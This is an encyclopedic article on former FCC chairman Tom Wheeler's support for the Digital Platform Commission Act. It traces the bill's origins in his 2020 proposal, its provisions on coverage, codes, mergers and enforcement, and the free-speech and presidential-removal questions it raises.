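# Tom Wheeler's support for the Digital Platform Commission Act

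## Wheeler's agency proposal, the bill, and what he said for it

The Digital Platform Commission Act is a bill in the United States Congress to create a federal agency for digital platforms, the online services that connect users with one another and with sellers, advertisers and publishers (such as Google's search engine, Facebook and Amazon's marketplace). Michael Bennet introduced it in the Senate in May 2022, and Peter Welch introduced a companion bill in the House a week later. The two reintroduced it together in 2023, and no version came to a vote. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), had proposed such an agency in 2020 and endorsed both 2022 bills.

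Wheeler is a businessman and author who led the FCC, the regulator of broadcasting, telephone and cable companies, from 2013 to 2017. He then became a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and at Harvard's Shorenstein Center, which studies media and politics. He wrote the 2020 proposal with Phil Verveer and Gene Kimmelman. Verveer, a lawyer, was the first lead counsel in the government suit that broke up the telephone monopoly AT&T, and later advised the FCC's chairman. Kimmelman is a consumer advocate who had worked in the Justice Department's Antitrust Division and led Public Knowledge, a group that campaigns for an open internet.

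Both sponsors are Democrats. Bennet has represented Colorado in the Senate since 2009 and before that ran Denver's public schools. Welch was Vermont's only member of the House from 2007 until he moved to the Senate in January 2023. At the October 2023 launch of his book, transcribed in Brookings' *Techlash* (2023), Wheeler recalled working with Welch while at the FCC.

All of them wanted a regulatory commission, a common type of agency in American government. Congress creates a commission by statute and puts it in charge of one industry or one kind of conduct. The president nominates the members, the Senate confirms them, and they serve fixed terms, usually with a cap on how many may come from one party. Within the limits of its statute, the commission can write rules with the force of law, investigate companies and penalize those that break the rules.

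Agencies make most such rules through notice-and-comment rulemaking. The agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and anyone may comment over the following weeks or months. The agency must consider the comments, and it then publishes a final rule with its reasons. A company that objects can sue, and a court will check the rule against the statute and the evidence the agency had before it. This process is slow, which is a large part of Wheeler's complaint about how Washington deals with technology companies.

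### The 2020 paper and the 2021 article

Wheeler, Verveer and Kimmelman (2020), in *New Digital Realities; New Oversight Solutions in the U.S.*, called on Congress to create a Digital Platform Agency. They began with the weakness of antitrust law, which was then Washington's main tool against the large platforms. An antitrust suit comes after the harm, and the company can carry on as before until the case ends. Their example was the government's case over American Express's rules for merchants, which began in October 2010 and ended at the Supreme Court in June 2018. Digital markets change so quickly that a remedy arriving after eight years may address a problem that no longer exists.

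The three also thought that antitrust law itself had narrowed. Since the 1970s, judges had largely adopted the view of the Chicago School of economics that most government intervention in competition does more harm than good, and that market power should be judged by its effect on consumers, chiefly on prices. That test works poorly for services that are free to users. Even a revived antitrust law, they argued, would do little about privacy, data security, hate speech or misinformation.

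Wheeler and his co-authors argued against giving the job to an existing agency. The obvious candidate was the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust and consumer-protection law across nearly the whole economy. They said the FTC was already stretched, and that old agencies had decades of precedent and habit from the industrial economy. They wanted commissioners and staff with "digital DNA", meaning real experience of the technology. To show how much faster technology now spread, they noted that the telephone took 125 years to connect a billion people and Android phones took less than six. The comparison is loose, since Android phones ran on networks that other companies had already built, but the point about regulators' reaction time still holds.

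The 2020 paper proposed a new agency to work alongside existing antitrust enforcement. The agency would act before harm occurred, based on two old common-law duties, and a Code Council of industry and public members would draft conduct rules for it. The paper discussed "concepts as opposed to specific statutory language", so there was no model bill for a congressional office to copy. At that stage, Wheeler hoped for action from the executive branch as much as from Congress. He told the news outlet Axios, which reported the proposal in *Former government officials argue for a new tech agency*, that a new administration might see it as "an appropriate challenge".

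In 2021 Wheeler made the case again, this time alone, in a Brookings article, *A focused federal agency is necessary to oversee Big Tech*. Much of it repeats the earlier argument, but he greatly expanded the history. Congress gave responsibility for radio to the Department of Commerce and Labor in 1912, moved it to a specialist Federal Radio Commission in 1927, and created the FCC in 1934. Also in 1934, it moved oversight of the securities markets from the FTC to a new Securities and Exchange Commission. After the crash of 2008, it moved some of the FTC's authority over consumer finance to a new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. A platform agency would be the next in this series. Wheeler also pointed out that the FTC's other responsibilities included funeral directors, robocalls and the labeling of hockey pucks.

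That history can also support a slower route. Mark MacCarthy, a Georgetown scholar who had endorsed Bennet's bill, observed in Brookings' *Congress eyes establishing a digital regulator* (2023) that Congress has often tried an existing regulator before building a new one. He suggested that Congress might do the same here by passing the standards, giving them to the FTC, and spinning off a separate agency once the limits of that arrangement became clear. Wheeler's own examples fit this pattern rather well, since a general-purpose department oversaw radio for fifteen years. Wheeler could reply that platforms grow too fast for Congress to wait that long.

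Wheeler also made an argument about remedies in the Brookings article. The breakup of AT&T, he wrote, depended on rules the FCC had set for connecting telephone networks, because judges and prosecutors had neither the expertise nor the time to run such a system. If the pending suits against Google and Facebook succeeded, the courts would face the same difficulty with no equivalent of the FCC to turn to. This argument is stronger than the one about speed because it holds even for someone who trusts antitrust law to reach the right verdict.

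Wheeler's other addition was a process for setting standards of behavior, modeled on the way engineers from competing companies agree on technical standards and revise them as the technology changes. Mobile networks went from 3G to 4G to 5G in this way. Under his proposal, public members would also take part, and the new agency would be in charge. If the participants failed to agree within a set time, the agency would write the rule itself by notice and comment.

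### Two Congresses, three bills

Bennet introduced S. 4201 on 12 May 2022. It went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, but the legislative tracker LegiScan's *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2022* (2022) lists no action by the committee. On 19 May, Welch introduced H.R. 7858, which Public Knowledge called "nearly identical". The House sent it to the committees on Energy and Commerce, Ways and Means, and Small Business, and LegiScan lists no further action. Neither bill had a cosponsor, and both died when that Congress ended in January 2023.

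The third bill, S. 1671, had better timing. Bennet and Welch, now both senators, introduced it on 18 May 2023, two days after Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate hearing that he supported a new agency for AI. Axios (2023) reported that the revised text dealt more explicitly with AI, but warned that Republicans averse to big government would still be hard to win over. The bill went to committee and got no further.

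In January 2024 the sponsors joined Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a Republican, in a letter asking the Senate's majority leader for a new regulator. Warren and Graham had introduced a rival agency bill together. Bennet's office published the letter as *Bennet, Graham, Warren, Welch Urge Leader Schumer to Establish New Agency* (2024). Welch was still promoting the Digital Platform Commission Act at a hearing that May, according to his office's *Welch Highlights Need for Independent Tech Agency to Protect Small Business* (2024).

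At Wheeler's book launch, Michael Nelson, an audience member who had worked on telecommunications law in the Clinton White House, told the panel that he loved what they were doing but put the odds of a comprehensive digital agency at one in a thousand. He blamed regulatory capture (an industry's tendency to end up steering its regulator), rent-seeking and campaign money. He had watched a short 1994 draft grow into a contradictory statute two years later, as each part of the industry added language to hold back the others. Neither senator really disputed the diagnosis, though Bennet had said earlier in the session that he was "absolutely sure" such an agency would be created before he died.

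### What Wheeler praised

There are three known statements by Wheeler on the bill from May 2022. On the day Bennet introduced it in the Senate, his office quoted Wheeler in the press release *Bennet Introduces Landmark Legislation to Establish Federal Commission to Oversee Digital Platforms* (2022). Wheeler called the bill "visionary" and said it mattered because it would create a new expert agency and because that agency would follow a "new agile regulatory model." He did not explain there what made the model agile.

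He did so a week later, in Welch's release, which the voter-information site Vote Smart preserves. He mentioned the agency only briefly and spent the rest of his statement on its method. He said the bill would replace industrial-era micromanagement with "agile risk management" and apply to consumer protection the process technology companies use to write their technical standards. He had made the same argument at greater length in his 2021 article.

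Wheeler's remaining statement appeared on 12 May in *Senate bill would create federal watchdog for Big Tech*, an ABC News report from Good Morning America. He called the bill "historic" and discussed the age of the existing regulators, whose statutes addressed "entirely different realities". "Let's create an inherently digital agency," he said. His quoted remarks do not mention risk management or standards.

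Wheeler supported both a new agency, as the ABC report suggested, and a new way of regulating, as Welch's release suggested, but he ranked the second higher. At the October 2023 event he said that the new agency was the headline of the bill, but that "the most important thing that they propose is a new structure" for how the agency should work. He listed agile behavioral codes in place of rigid rules, and risk management in place of micromanagement.

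None of the three statements from May 2022 mentions the duty of care or the duty to deal, which the 2020 paper had made the legal foundation of the whole scheme. Little can be concluded from the omission, because a sponsor's office collects endorsements to help a bill along, and nobody uses such a quotation to list reservations. The statements are good evidence of what Wheeler liked, but they don't establish whether he liked everything in the bill.

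Verveer endorsed the Senate bill in the same release as Wheeler, speaking in a personal capacity, but for different reasons. He praised its respect for the First Amendment and said that it would preserve the value of the platforms while discouraging their misuse. Neither release quotes Kimmelman, and no public statement by him on the bill has been found. His employment may explain this. MacCarthy said in August 2023 that Kimmelman had recently stepped down from a senior post at the Justice Department, and serving officials do not normally endorse bills in a senator's press release.

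### Where the bill came from

Harold Feld, a senior vice president at Public Knowledge, proposed a similar agency before Wheeler did, in a 2019 book, *The Case for the Digital Platform Act*, for which Wheeler wrote the foreword. Feld wanted a specialist regulator that could require dominant platforms to open their systems to competitors, stop them from favoring their own products and restrict their acquisitions. Like Wheeler, he did not draft legislation, and he said in Public Knowledge's announcement of the book that it was "not the text of a needed law".

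When Bennet's bill appeared, Public Knowledge announced that it drew on concepts "first articulated" in Feld's book and on advocacy by several of the group's people, including Kimmelman, a former president. The announcement did not mention Wheeler. A month later, in a notice for a webinar on the bill, Public Knowledge (2022) said the new agency "draws heavily on work by" both Feld and Wheeler. The speakers included Wheeler and the deputy chiefs of staff of Bennet and Welch. The notice is the closest thing to a contemporary statement that Feld and Wheeler influenced the bill. But it came from an advocacy group crediting its own employee and a guest speaker, and the two staff members' participation shows only that their offices were working with Feld and Wheeler to promote the bill once it existed.

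The sponsors later credited Wheeler with the idea. At the October 2023 launch party for his book, Bennet called him "the progenitor" or "father" of the idea that an agency should handle these problems, and Welch said that he and Bennet had reached their view "with Tom's leadership". Speakers at a book launch are likely to be generous to the author. Still, two legislators naming the source of their own idea is real evidence that Wheeler influenced their thinking, though it doesn't show who drafted which clause.

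Welch had also been moving publicly toward the idea for some time. At a House hearing on 25 March 2021, he asked the heads of Facebook, Twitter and Google whether they would support a new agency with powers to make and enforce rules, and he then wrote to colleagues about it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Vermont Rep. Peter Welch proposes new regulatory agency to oversee Big Tech*. By May 2022 he was drafting his own legislation. Bennet attributed his interest to the disinformation he had seen while serving on the Senate Intelligence Committee and to social media's effects on his own children, according to Zakrzewski's *Senator to introduce bill giving Big Tech its own federal watchdog* (2022). Neither man's motive depended on Wheeler's proposal, although both acted after he had published it.

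The bill's text offers a better clue to Wheeler's influence than the speeches do. Hendrix (2022), in *Digital Platform Commission Act Introduced in U.S. Senate*, quotes from the bill a "risk management regulatory approach" and a "Code Council" that develops "behavioral codes". All three terms are in the 2020 paper. Risk management is a common phrase, but it would be unusual for two groups to independently invent a Code Council that drafts behavioral codes for a platform regulator, and Public Knowledge's summary of Feld's book mentions no such body. The most likely explanation is that someone in Bennet's office had read Wheeler's proposal, though this is an inference from the resemblance. No published memo, early draft or staff account shows Bennet's staff consulting Wheeler or Feld while they wrote the bill, and the acknowledgments of the 2020 paper name nobody from either sponsor's office.

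*Building the Digital Platform Commission*, by Feld and Lisa Macpherson of Public Knowledge, is the group's detailed design for an independent body similar to the FCC. The paper cannot have been a source for the bill, though the agencies they propose have almost the same name. New America's *Building a Better Big Tech Mouse Trap* (2025) confirms that the paper's launch event took place on 28 April 2025, nearly three years after Bennet's first version of the bill. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Public Knowledge Pushes for Digital Platform Regulator*, the paper itself discusses the 2022 bill as an earlier proposal, so any borrowing ran from the bill to the paper.

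## The regulator's mandate and the companies it would cover

### The two duties and risk management

The 2020 proposal's legal foundation is the duty of care and the duty to deal. Both come from the common law, the rules that judges have built up case by case over centuries. Wheeler, Verveer and Kimmelman explained them in an appendix to *New Digital Realities; New Oversight Solutions* (2020). Under the duty of care, anyone who sells goods or services must anticipate the harm these may cause and reduce it. Their example was the steam locomotive, whose smokestack threw out hot cinders that could set fire to barns and hayricks along the track. The law required railroad companies to foresee such fires and guard against them. Courts later held car manufacturers to the same duty, even for faulty parts that another company had made.

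The car parts are the closer parallel to a platform, since most of what a platform carries comes from others. But the three authors applied the duty mostly to data. A platform would have to handle personal information prudently, design its products to limit privacy and security risks, and hold each person's data in trust.

The duty to deal requires the owner of an essential service, usually a monopoly, to give others access to it without discrimination. Congress imposed such a rule on the telegraph in the Pacific Telegraph Act of 1860. The authors argued that data is the essential asset on the internet. Facebook overtook Myspace in the 2000s by offering a better product, but a competitor with a better product than Facebook's today would start without the store of user data that advertisers pay for. Dominant platforms would therefore have to open their interfaces to competitors, let data move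 between services and stop unduly favoring their own products. The model was the FCC's rule that let telephone customers keep their numbers when they changed carriers.

The agency could also enforce the duty of care and the duty to deal through general rules, whereas a farmer whose hayrick burned had to sue after the fire. The authors said only Congress could arrange this, because antitrust law contains no duty of care and rarely imposes a duty to deal.

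They called the method risk management. A traditional utility regulator watches a company's costs and approves its prices. The Digital Platform Agency would instead decide what outcomes the market should produce and intervene against the conduct most dangerous to competition and consumers. The two approaches overlap somewhat, because the appendix also has the agency giving guidance on how companies should split the costs of connecting their systems, which is close to setting prices.

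### What the bill would make binding

The U.S. Senate's *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023* (2023) includes both duties and risk management, but only in section 2(b), as a sense of Congress, a statement of opinion that guides an agency but does not bind it. Under that section, the Commission should ground its rules in the two duties "insofar as those principles are relevant and practical", and a similar phrase limits risk management. The Office of Senator Michael Bennet's eight-page *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2022 Section-by-Section Summary* (2022) mentions neither duty.

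The binding mandate is in section 4. The Commission must regulate platforms "consistent with the public interest, convenience, and necessity", a formula familiar from the FCC's own statute, and promote seven things "so far as possible":

1. access to platforms for civic engagement and for economic and educational opportunities;
2. access to government services and public safety;
3. competition that encourages new services, lower prices and better quality;
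4. prevention of harmful concentrations of private power over critical digital infrastructure;
5. a competitive marketplace of ideas, with diverse views at local, state and national levels;
6. protection of consumers from deceptive, unfair or abusive practices;
7. algorithmic processes that are fair, transparent and safe.

This gives the regulator much more discretion than the two duties would. Suppose the Commission ordered a large social network to offer every user a feed in date order. An agency bound by the 2020 design would have to name a harm the network should have foreseen or an essential service it was withholding. The Commission could cite the seventh purpose and explain why the existing feed was unfair or unsafe. If the network sued, proving that it had taken reasonable care would not be enough to win, because the statute does not require the Commission to show carelessness.

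The change also helps platforms in one respect. A statutory duty of care would bind them from the day it took effect, but under the bill, a platform that ignored a foreseeable harm would generally break no provision until the Commission had written a rule about it. Injured people could sue under the bill to enforce the act and the Commission's rules, but they would still have to rely on ordinary negligence law for any claim of general carelessness.

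A judge unsure what "unfair" or "safe" meant could use Section 2(b) as evidence of what Congress intended. Such evidence has mattered more since 2024, when the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. But a judge could not strike down a rule solely because the Commission had ignored the duty of care.

Section 5 keeps the practical content of the duty to deal by listing data portability and interoperability (the ability of separate systems to exchange data) among possible rules for the largest platforms. The Commission would have 180 days from the confirmation of its third member to decide whether to write such rules, but the 2023 text requires it to establish an age-appropriate design code. That code does not appear in the official summary of the 2022 bill or in the 2020 appendix.

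### Which companies

The 2020 proposal gave the duty of care a wider reach than the duty to deal. The agency would oversee all digital platforms, while trying not to burden small ones, but the duty to deal would apply only to platforms that were systemically important because they were dominant or essential. The proposal quoted Arterburn, a law professor of the 1920s, who had observed that the businesses with a duty to serve may change with economic conditions, while the duty to use care does not. Its main sign of systemic importance was bottleneck power, which a company has when most consumers rely on a single service for some activity, so that any business wanting to reach them must go through that service.

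The bill covers digital platforms in general but exempts some. It defines a digital platform as an online service that acts as an intermediary between users, and between users and those offering goods and services, including the service itself. Read literally, the "and" joining these two roles would exclude a service that performed only one. Bennet's office used "or" in its summary of the 2022 version, which is surely what the drafters meant.

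The bill would exempt small platforms, as defined by the Small Business Administration, unless the Commission finds them systemically important. It would also exempt organizations whose primary purpose is delivering news that they write, edit and report themselves. A site that only gathers other people's news would not qualify for that exemption. The Commission could also decline to use its jurisdiction over a platform or class of platforms because of size, revenue, market share or another attribute, and could reverse that decision later.

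The Commission would have to designate a platform as systemically important if it is open to the public on one side, has "significant engagement among users", does business mainly across state or national borders, and has significant nationwide economic, social or political impacts. The Commission would define those impacts through notice-and-comment rulemaking. It could consider a platform's market power, its number of daily users, its influence on the spread of news, the harm caused by exclusion from it, and how much businesses depend on it to reach customers.

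The engagement criterion is problematic. The bill's examples are private groups, public groups and shared posts, which come close to describing Facebook, and a social network would easily meet the criterion. Blaze Media's *Democratic Sens. Bennet and Welch seek to create new federal agency*, a hostile report, named Twitter and Meta as companies that would meet all four criteria, which is hard to dispute.

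The bill's coverage of Amazon's marketplace is less certain. Customers there deal mostly with sellers, and the bill's definition of a platform separates "users" from the "entities offering goods and services". On that reading, a sale is not engagement among users. However, the bill elsewhere uses the term "business users", which suggests that sellers can count. Amazon also publishes customer reviews, which are posts that other users can see. The Commission could probably designate the marketplace, but Amazon would have a respectable argument against this in court.

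A search engine has the best case for avoiding designation. People who search on Google interact with an index, websites and advertisers, but hardly at all with one another. Google's market power would not make up for this, because it counts only toward the fourth criterion and a platform must meet all four. The Commission could designate YouTube, which Google owns and where users post videos and comments, but that would not obviously cover search. The Commission might also argue that the four criteria determine only when it must designate a platform and leave it free to designate others. But the text permits designation only "in accordance with this section", and the section provides no other way to designate a platform.

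The bill's test might leave Google's search engine under the Commission's general rules but outside the rules on interoperability and the special review of mergers. This looks like a drafting mistake, since the bill's definition of an algorithmic process expressly mentions search results. Wheeler and his co-authors also put online search first in their list of markets dominated by a few firms, and their bottleneck test would easily cover Google's search engine.

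### Wider aims, and a say over mergers

The appendix gave the Digital Platform Agency two jobs, protecting consumers and protecting competition. The bill's purposes also include civic engagement and the marketplace of ideas, and its findings blame platforms for spreading disinformation and hate speech, enabling addiction and "abetting the collapse of trusted local journalism". Findings explain a law but confer no power, though the Office of Senator Michael Bennet presented these problems as a reason to create a new agency. RealClearPolicy's *Federal Digital Platform Commission Would Be Big Mistake* (2022) treated these broader aims as the bill's central fault, arguing that the idea of such an agency had circulated for years mainly as a complement to antitrust enforcement and that Bennet had gone "way beyond that".

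The wider aims matter most for mergers. Under the 2020 design, the agency would advise the FTC and the Justice Department on deals involving systemically important firms and, when asked, on investigations.

American companies must already notify the FTC and the Justice Department before completing a large merger. Under section 15 of the bill, the Commission would receive the same notice whenever the buyer or the target was a systemically important digital platform. It could demand more information and then issue a recommendation on whether the deal violated any of its seven purposes. The two agencies would have to give the recommendation "substantial weight". They could rely on it to reject a deal or impose conditions "even if the covered acquisition does not violate the antitrust laws". As Hendrix noted, this power was already in the 2022 bill.

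If a social network bought a company that supplies software to local newspapers, an antitrust case might be weak because the two firms do not compete. The Commission could still object that the deal endangered diverse local views, since protecting them is part of its fifth purpose.

To stop a merger, the antitrust agencies ordinarily have to persuade a judge that it would harm competition. Section 15 contains no instruction for a judge when a merger passes that test but fails one of the Commission's, so the outcome is unclear. Under section 4, nothing in the bill modifies or supersedes the antitrust laws. The two sections are compatible if section 15 creates a separate ground for blocking a merger, but a company with a large merger at stake would litigate the point.

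### The free-speech objection

Carl Szabo, general counsel of NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, said that the bill would "give the government more control over our digital lives" and accused its supporters of wanting to control speech. Techdirt's *Everyone's Got Terrible Regulations For Internet Companies* (2022) argues more fully that the First Amendment protects disinformation and hate speech, so a regulator created in response to them is flawed from the start. It also argues that recommendations are speech, because they are opinions about what somebody should read or watch, yet the bill invites rules to keep recommendation systems free of "harmful, abusive, anticompetitive, or deceptive bias". The article rejects the comparison with the FCC, whose authority over expression has always been narrow and rests on matters such as the scarcity of radio frequencies.

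Supporters answer that the bill respects the First Amendment, as Verveer said when he endorsed it. The text partly supports this claim. Most of its provisions on content require disclosure. Platforms would have to publish their moderation policies, assess the spread of harmful content and open those assessments to outside audit. None of the provisions requires a platform to remove a post. But the Communications Act, from which the bill borrows much of its structure, has a clause denying the FCC any power of censorship. The bill has no equivalent, though its sponsors could easily have added one.

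The rule on biased recommendations is the hardest to defend in court. Daphne Keller of Stanford Law School, whom MediaPost quoted in its report on the bill, had written that such laws in general would not be "automatically unconstitutional" but would face "major uphill battles". Defending them became harder in 2024, when the Supreme Court said in *Moody v. NetChoice* that a platform engages in protected expression when it selects and orders posts in its main feed according to its own standards. Rules on data portability are much easier to defend, so a court could strike down the recommendation rule and leave them in place.

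Techdirt also worried about who would use the power, asking how a Democratic senator could fail to imagine a Trump administration writing rules against "deceptive bias". A year later, Blaze Media feared that commissioners chosen by President Biden would use the same bill against Elon Musk's Twitter. Both fears depend on how much control a president would have over the Commission.

### Independence from the president

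Next TV's *Proposal Envisions Federal 'Digital Platform Agency' to Oversee Rampant Big Tech* described the agency proposed in 2020 as an independent regulator, but the appendix on its key features does not specify how many commissioners it would have, how long they would serve or who could dismiss them. The bill specifies most of these details: five commissioners would serve five-year terms, no more than three could come from one party, and the president would choose the chair. The bill staggers the terms of the Code Council's members but not those of the commissioners, so the first five commissioners' terms could run out at about the same time.

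The bill does not protect commissioners from dismissal. The FTC's statute allows the president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The bill instead follows the FCC's statute, which, as The Regulatory Review's *The Demise of Agency Independence and the FCC* points out, has no such limit. When Bennet introduced the bill, its supporters could still hope that judges would infer some protection, as they sometimes had for other commissions.

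The Supreme Court ended that hope in *Trump v. Slaughter*. President Trump had fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in 2025 without alleging any misconduct, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled 6–3 against her and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected FTC commissioners. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies in-house and files suits for the United States. Because the Constitution gives that power to the president, he concluded, the president must be able to fire those who use it.

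The Federal Digital Platform Commission would do all of these things. The ruling does not invalidate any part of the bill, which contains no removal protection, but it almost certainly prevents Congress from adding one. The Court upheld removal protection for the Federal Reserve's governors the same day because of that institution's distinct history, which a new platform regulator would lack.

The party limit is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because it caps the president's party at three seats but reserves none for anyone else. A president could fire the two opposition commissioners and leave their seats empty, and the remaining three would be a quorum. Blair Levin, a former FCC chief of staff, argues in the Technology Policy Institute's *The “Particular Dangers” of Slaughter’s Impact on the FCC* that the nearly identical clause in the FCC's statute might still guarantee the minority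 party a place, though he does not expect such a claim to win. Levin also describes a petition asking the FCC to deny Disney's broadcast licenses, partly because of alleged partisan bias in ABC's programs. He doubts that the courts would uphold such a denial, but the petition shows how someone might try to use a broad public-interest mandate against a company's speech.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests that Congress could also require more commissioners to be present, or more votes, before an agency acts. If the bill required four votes for a new rule, three commissioners from the president's party could not adopt one alone, even after the president had fired the others. The drafters may once have considered something similar, because the 2023 text provides that vacancies do not limit the Commission's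 powers except under section 9(e), on the repeal of earlier rules, but the bill contains no section 9(e). The Congressional Research Service warns, however, that stricter attendance or voting requirements can leave an agency slow or unable to act.

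## How rules would be written and enforced

### Why Wheeler wanted a Code Council

Wheeler proposed to address slow regulation by having the people who build the technology help write the rules. *New Digital Realities; New Oversight Solutions*, which he co-wrote, argued that American agencies had copied the top-down management of the factories they oversaw and issued detailed rules. This worked while technology spread slowly, but software changes too quickly for regulators to spend years on a rule. Factories, by contrast, did not reach 50 percent electrification until four decades after the first central power station opened.

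The three authors also wanted to answer the companies' complaints that detailed rules are too rigid and that broad standards create "regulatory uncertainty". Together, these objections rule out any regulation. The authors proposed that Congress enact broad duties and that the Code Council turn them into specific codes.

The oldest precedent in the paper dates from 1895, when sprinkler manufacturers and insurance companies met in Boston because no two sprinkler installations followed the same pattern. They agreed on a common code and created the National Fire Protection Association, which now has more than 275 codes and standards. Governments have adopted many of them into law, including the National Electrical Code. The comparison is somewhat generous to platforms, because insurers lose money when buildings burn and so had good reason to want a strict code, while a social network has no such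 reason to want a code that helps its users leave.

The mobile phone industry's consumer code is a more awkward precedent, as the authors acknowledged. One of them, evidently Wheeler, had helped establish the code as an alternative to regulation. Years later, as a regulator, he pressed the companies to add a promise to unlock phones that customers had paid for, so that they would work on a competitor's network. All the major companies kept the promise, but some others did not. Writing the code had also been slow, because the need for consensus gave every company a veto.

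In two other cases, the government stepped in after voluntary arrangements failed. In 1968 the electricity industry formed the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which issued voluntary policies until the Northeast blackout of 2003. Congress then required binding standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission put the same body in charge of writing and enforcing them. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority ordered the nine largest banks in 2016 to create and fund an organization to set common standards for sharing customers' account data with competitors. An earlier initiative had failed because the banks would not cooperate. By mid-2020, 90 British banks not covered by the order were following the organization's standards anyway. The European Union required its banks to share data but didn't specify how, and it ended up without a common standard. The British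 scheme, called Open Banking, is the closest precedent to Wheeler's proposal because it used an industry body to make data portable.

### The two councils

The council in the U.S. Senate's 2023 text is recognizably the one in the 2020 paper, with a different balance of seats.

| | 2020 paper | Bill (2023 text) |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Half industry, half public; no total given | 18: six from platforms, six from public-interest groups and academia, six technical experts |
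| Appointment | Not specified | By the Commission's chair, with the Commission's approval |
| Terms | Three years, staggered | Three years, staggered |
| Meetings | At least monthly, with public debate | At least monthly, in public |
| Chair | Alternates yearly between industry and public | Alternates yearly between platform and public-interest members |
| Output | Enforceable codes | Voluntary or enforceable codes, technical standards and other policies |
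| Power to make rules | None | None |

The technical experts would often decide the outcome. In the 2020 design, industry members hold half the seats, so they could block a draft by voting together. The bill does not specify what majority the council needs. If it is a simple majority, the six platform members would need three allies to tie a vote.

The bill also permits voluntary codes, which is odd given how the wireless and electricity precedents turned out. The 2020 paper called for mandatory standards.

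### One code, two timetables

Suppose the agency wants a code that lets people move their contacts, posts and photos from a large social network to a competitor. Under the 2020 design, the agency would vote to begin, and the council would have up to six months to collect evidence and send in a draft, along with minority reports if members disagreed. The public would then have up to three months to comment. After reviewing the draft and the comments, the agency could adopt, reject or amend the code line by line, and it would have to publish its reasons. The paper sets no deadline for the agency's review.

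Under the bill, the council would vote on its draft code 180 to 360 days after the process began. The Commission would then take comments for 45 to 90 days, so the two stages would last about seven and a half to fifteen months in total. The Commission would next decide whether to adopt the code, with or without changes, and explain its decision. It would have to carry out that decision by issuing rules through ordinary notice-and-comment rulemaking under section 553 of title 5.

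It is unclear whether this means a second round of comments, though the order of the steps suggests that it does. The Commission could try to save time by publishing the council's draft as a proposed rule, so that one comment period served both purposes, and a court might well accept this. A cautious lawyer would probably advise against it, because any platform that disliked the code could sue over the shortcut. The 2020 design might have had the same problem, since it also called for the agency to follow the Administrative Procedure Act, which contains section 553.

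The 180-day minimum is harder to defend. If all 18 members agreed in the second month on a format for exported data, they would still have to wait four more months to vote. The delay gives outsiders time to respond, which the comment period already does.

The bill sets a comment period of 45 to 90 days on the council's recommendation but no deadline for the Commission's decision. The *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023 Section-by-Section Summary* (2023) from Senator Bennet's office makes the process look faster by stating that the Commission must approve or reject the recommendation between 45 and 90 days after receiving it, but a court would follow the bill.

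The council would have a limited role in the bill's most urgent code, the age-appropriate design code. The Commission would have to establish that code within 180 days of its third member's confirmation, but the council could not vote on a draft until 180 days after starting work. The bill therefore has the Commission write the first draft itself, with input from the council "as appropriate".

The bill keeps Wheeler's process but loses much of the speed he praised, because the council's work comes on top of ordinary rulemaking. The council would save time only if companies were less likely to fight a code they had helped to write. That is plausible for a technical standard that places little burden on them, but much less so for data portability, which could lead users to leave the largest platforms. The Commission must review each code at least every five years and may do so sooner, but revision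 could also be slow because changing a binding code would ordinarily require another rulemaking.

A platform could also petition the Commission not to enforce a code or other rule. The petition would lapse if the Commission did not grant it within 18 months, or 21 with an extension. By contrast, under the Communications Act, a telephone company's petition of this kind is granted automatically if the FCC does not deny it in time.

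### Acting without the council

Both designs let the regulator write rules on its own. Wheeler and his co-authors described this power as a backstop and an incentive, since companies that stalled in the council would risk a rule they had not helped draft. Under the 2020 design, the agency would publish its proposal and take comments, including from the council, for up to six months. Except in an emergency, adopting the rule would take at least six months.

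Section 9 of the bill gives the Commission the same power without the six-month minimum. The Commission must tailor its rules to the size and dominance of the platforms, but otherwise it follows only the ordinary procedure. This makes the threat to uncooperative companies more credible. It also gives a Commission in a hurry good reason to bypass the council, whose route takes at least 225 days before the final rulemaking step. In *New Digital Realities; New Oversight Solutions*, Wheeler and his co-authors wanted the agency to prefer the cooperative route, but the bill states no such preference.

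### Enforcement and penalties

Under the 2020 paper's proposal, the agency could seek injunctions and impose fines. People harmed by a violation would have three years to take their case to the agency or a federal court.

The bill keeps that choice. The Commission forwards each complaint to the platform, which can settle it by compensating the person who complained. If the platform does not, the Commission must investigate and issue an order within 180 days of the complaint, and it can award damages. It cannot dismiss a complaint merely because the complainant suffered no direct damage, so an advocacy group could bring one on behalf of the public. State attorneys general can also complain to the Commission, or sue in federal court on behalf of their residents. If a president's appointees lose interest in enforcement, the states and private plaintiffs could continue enforcing the law without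 them.

The Commission could also order a platform to stop a violation or repay its victims. A platform that knowingly broke the law would also owe a civil penalty, and each day of a continuing violation would count as a separate offense. The Commission would set the penalty at whatever amount it thought necessary to deter future violations, up to a yearly total of 15 percent of the platform's global revenue for the previous year. The European Union's Digital Markets Act has a limit of 10 percent for a first offense.

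The bill's sections on private and state lawsuits cover violations of both the act and the Commission's rules, but the section on the Commission's own orders and penalties mentions only violations of "this Act". A platform that ignored the data-portability code could argue that it had broken a rule but not the act, and so owed no penalty. A judge would probably reject this argument, because most of the platforms' obligations would be in the rules and the penalty would otherwise apply to very little. But the 2020 paper expressly covered violations of both, and the bill could have done so in a few words.

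### Research and money

Wheeler and his co-authors wanted the agency to gather its own facts, since a regulator that depends on companies for information will find it hard to challenge them. The bill would create a research office with at least 20 employees. The office could give grants to outside researchers, who would have to publish their findings. The Commission would also run a pilot program giving vetted academics access to data it had collected from platforms, and it could train unpaid engineers and data scientists to watch for violations.

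The bill authorizes $100 million for the Commission's first year, fiscal 2023, rising to $500 million a year from 2027 through 2032. The larger amount is more than the FTC received for 2023, which was about $430 million. Congress would still have to appropriate the authorized money, and the platforms could lobby against it every year.

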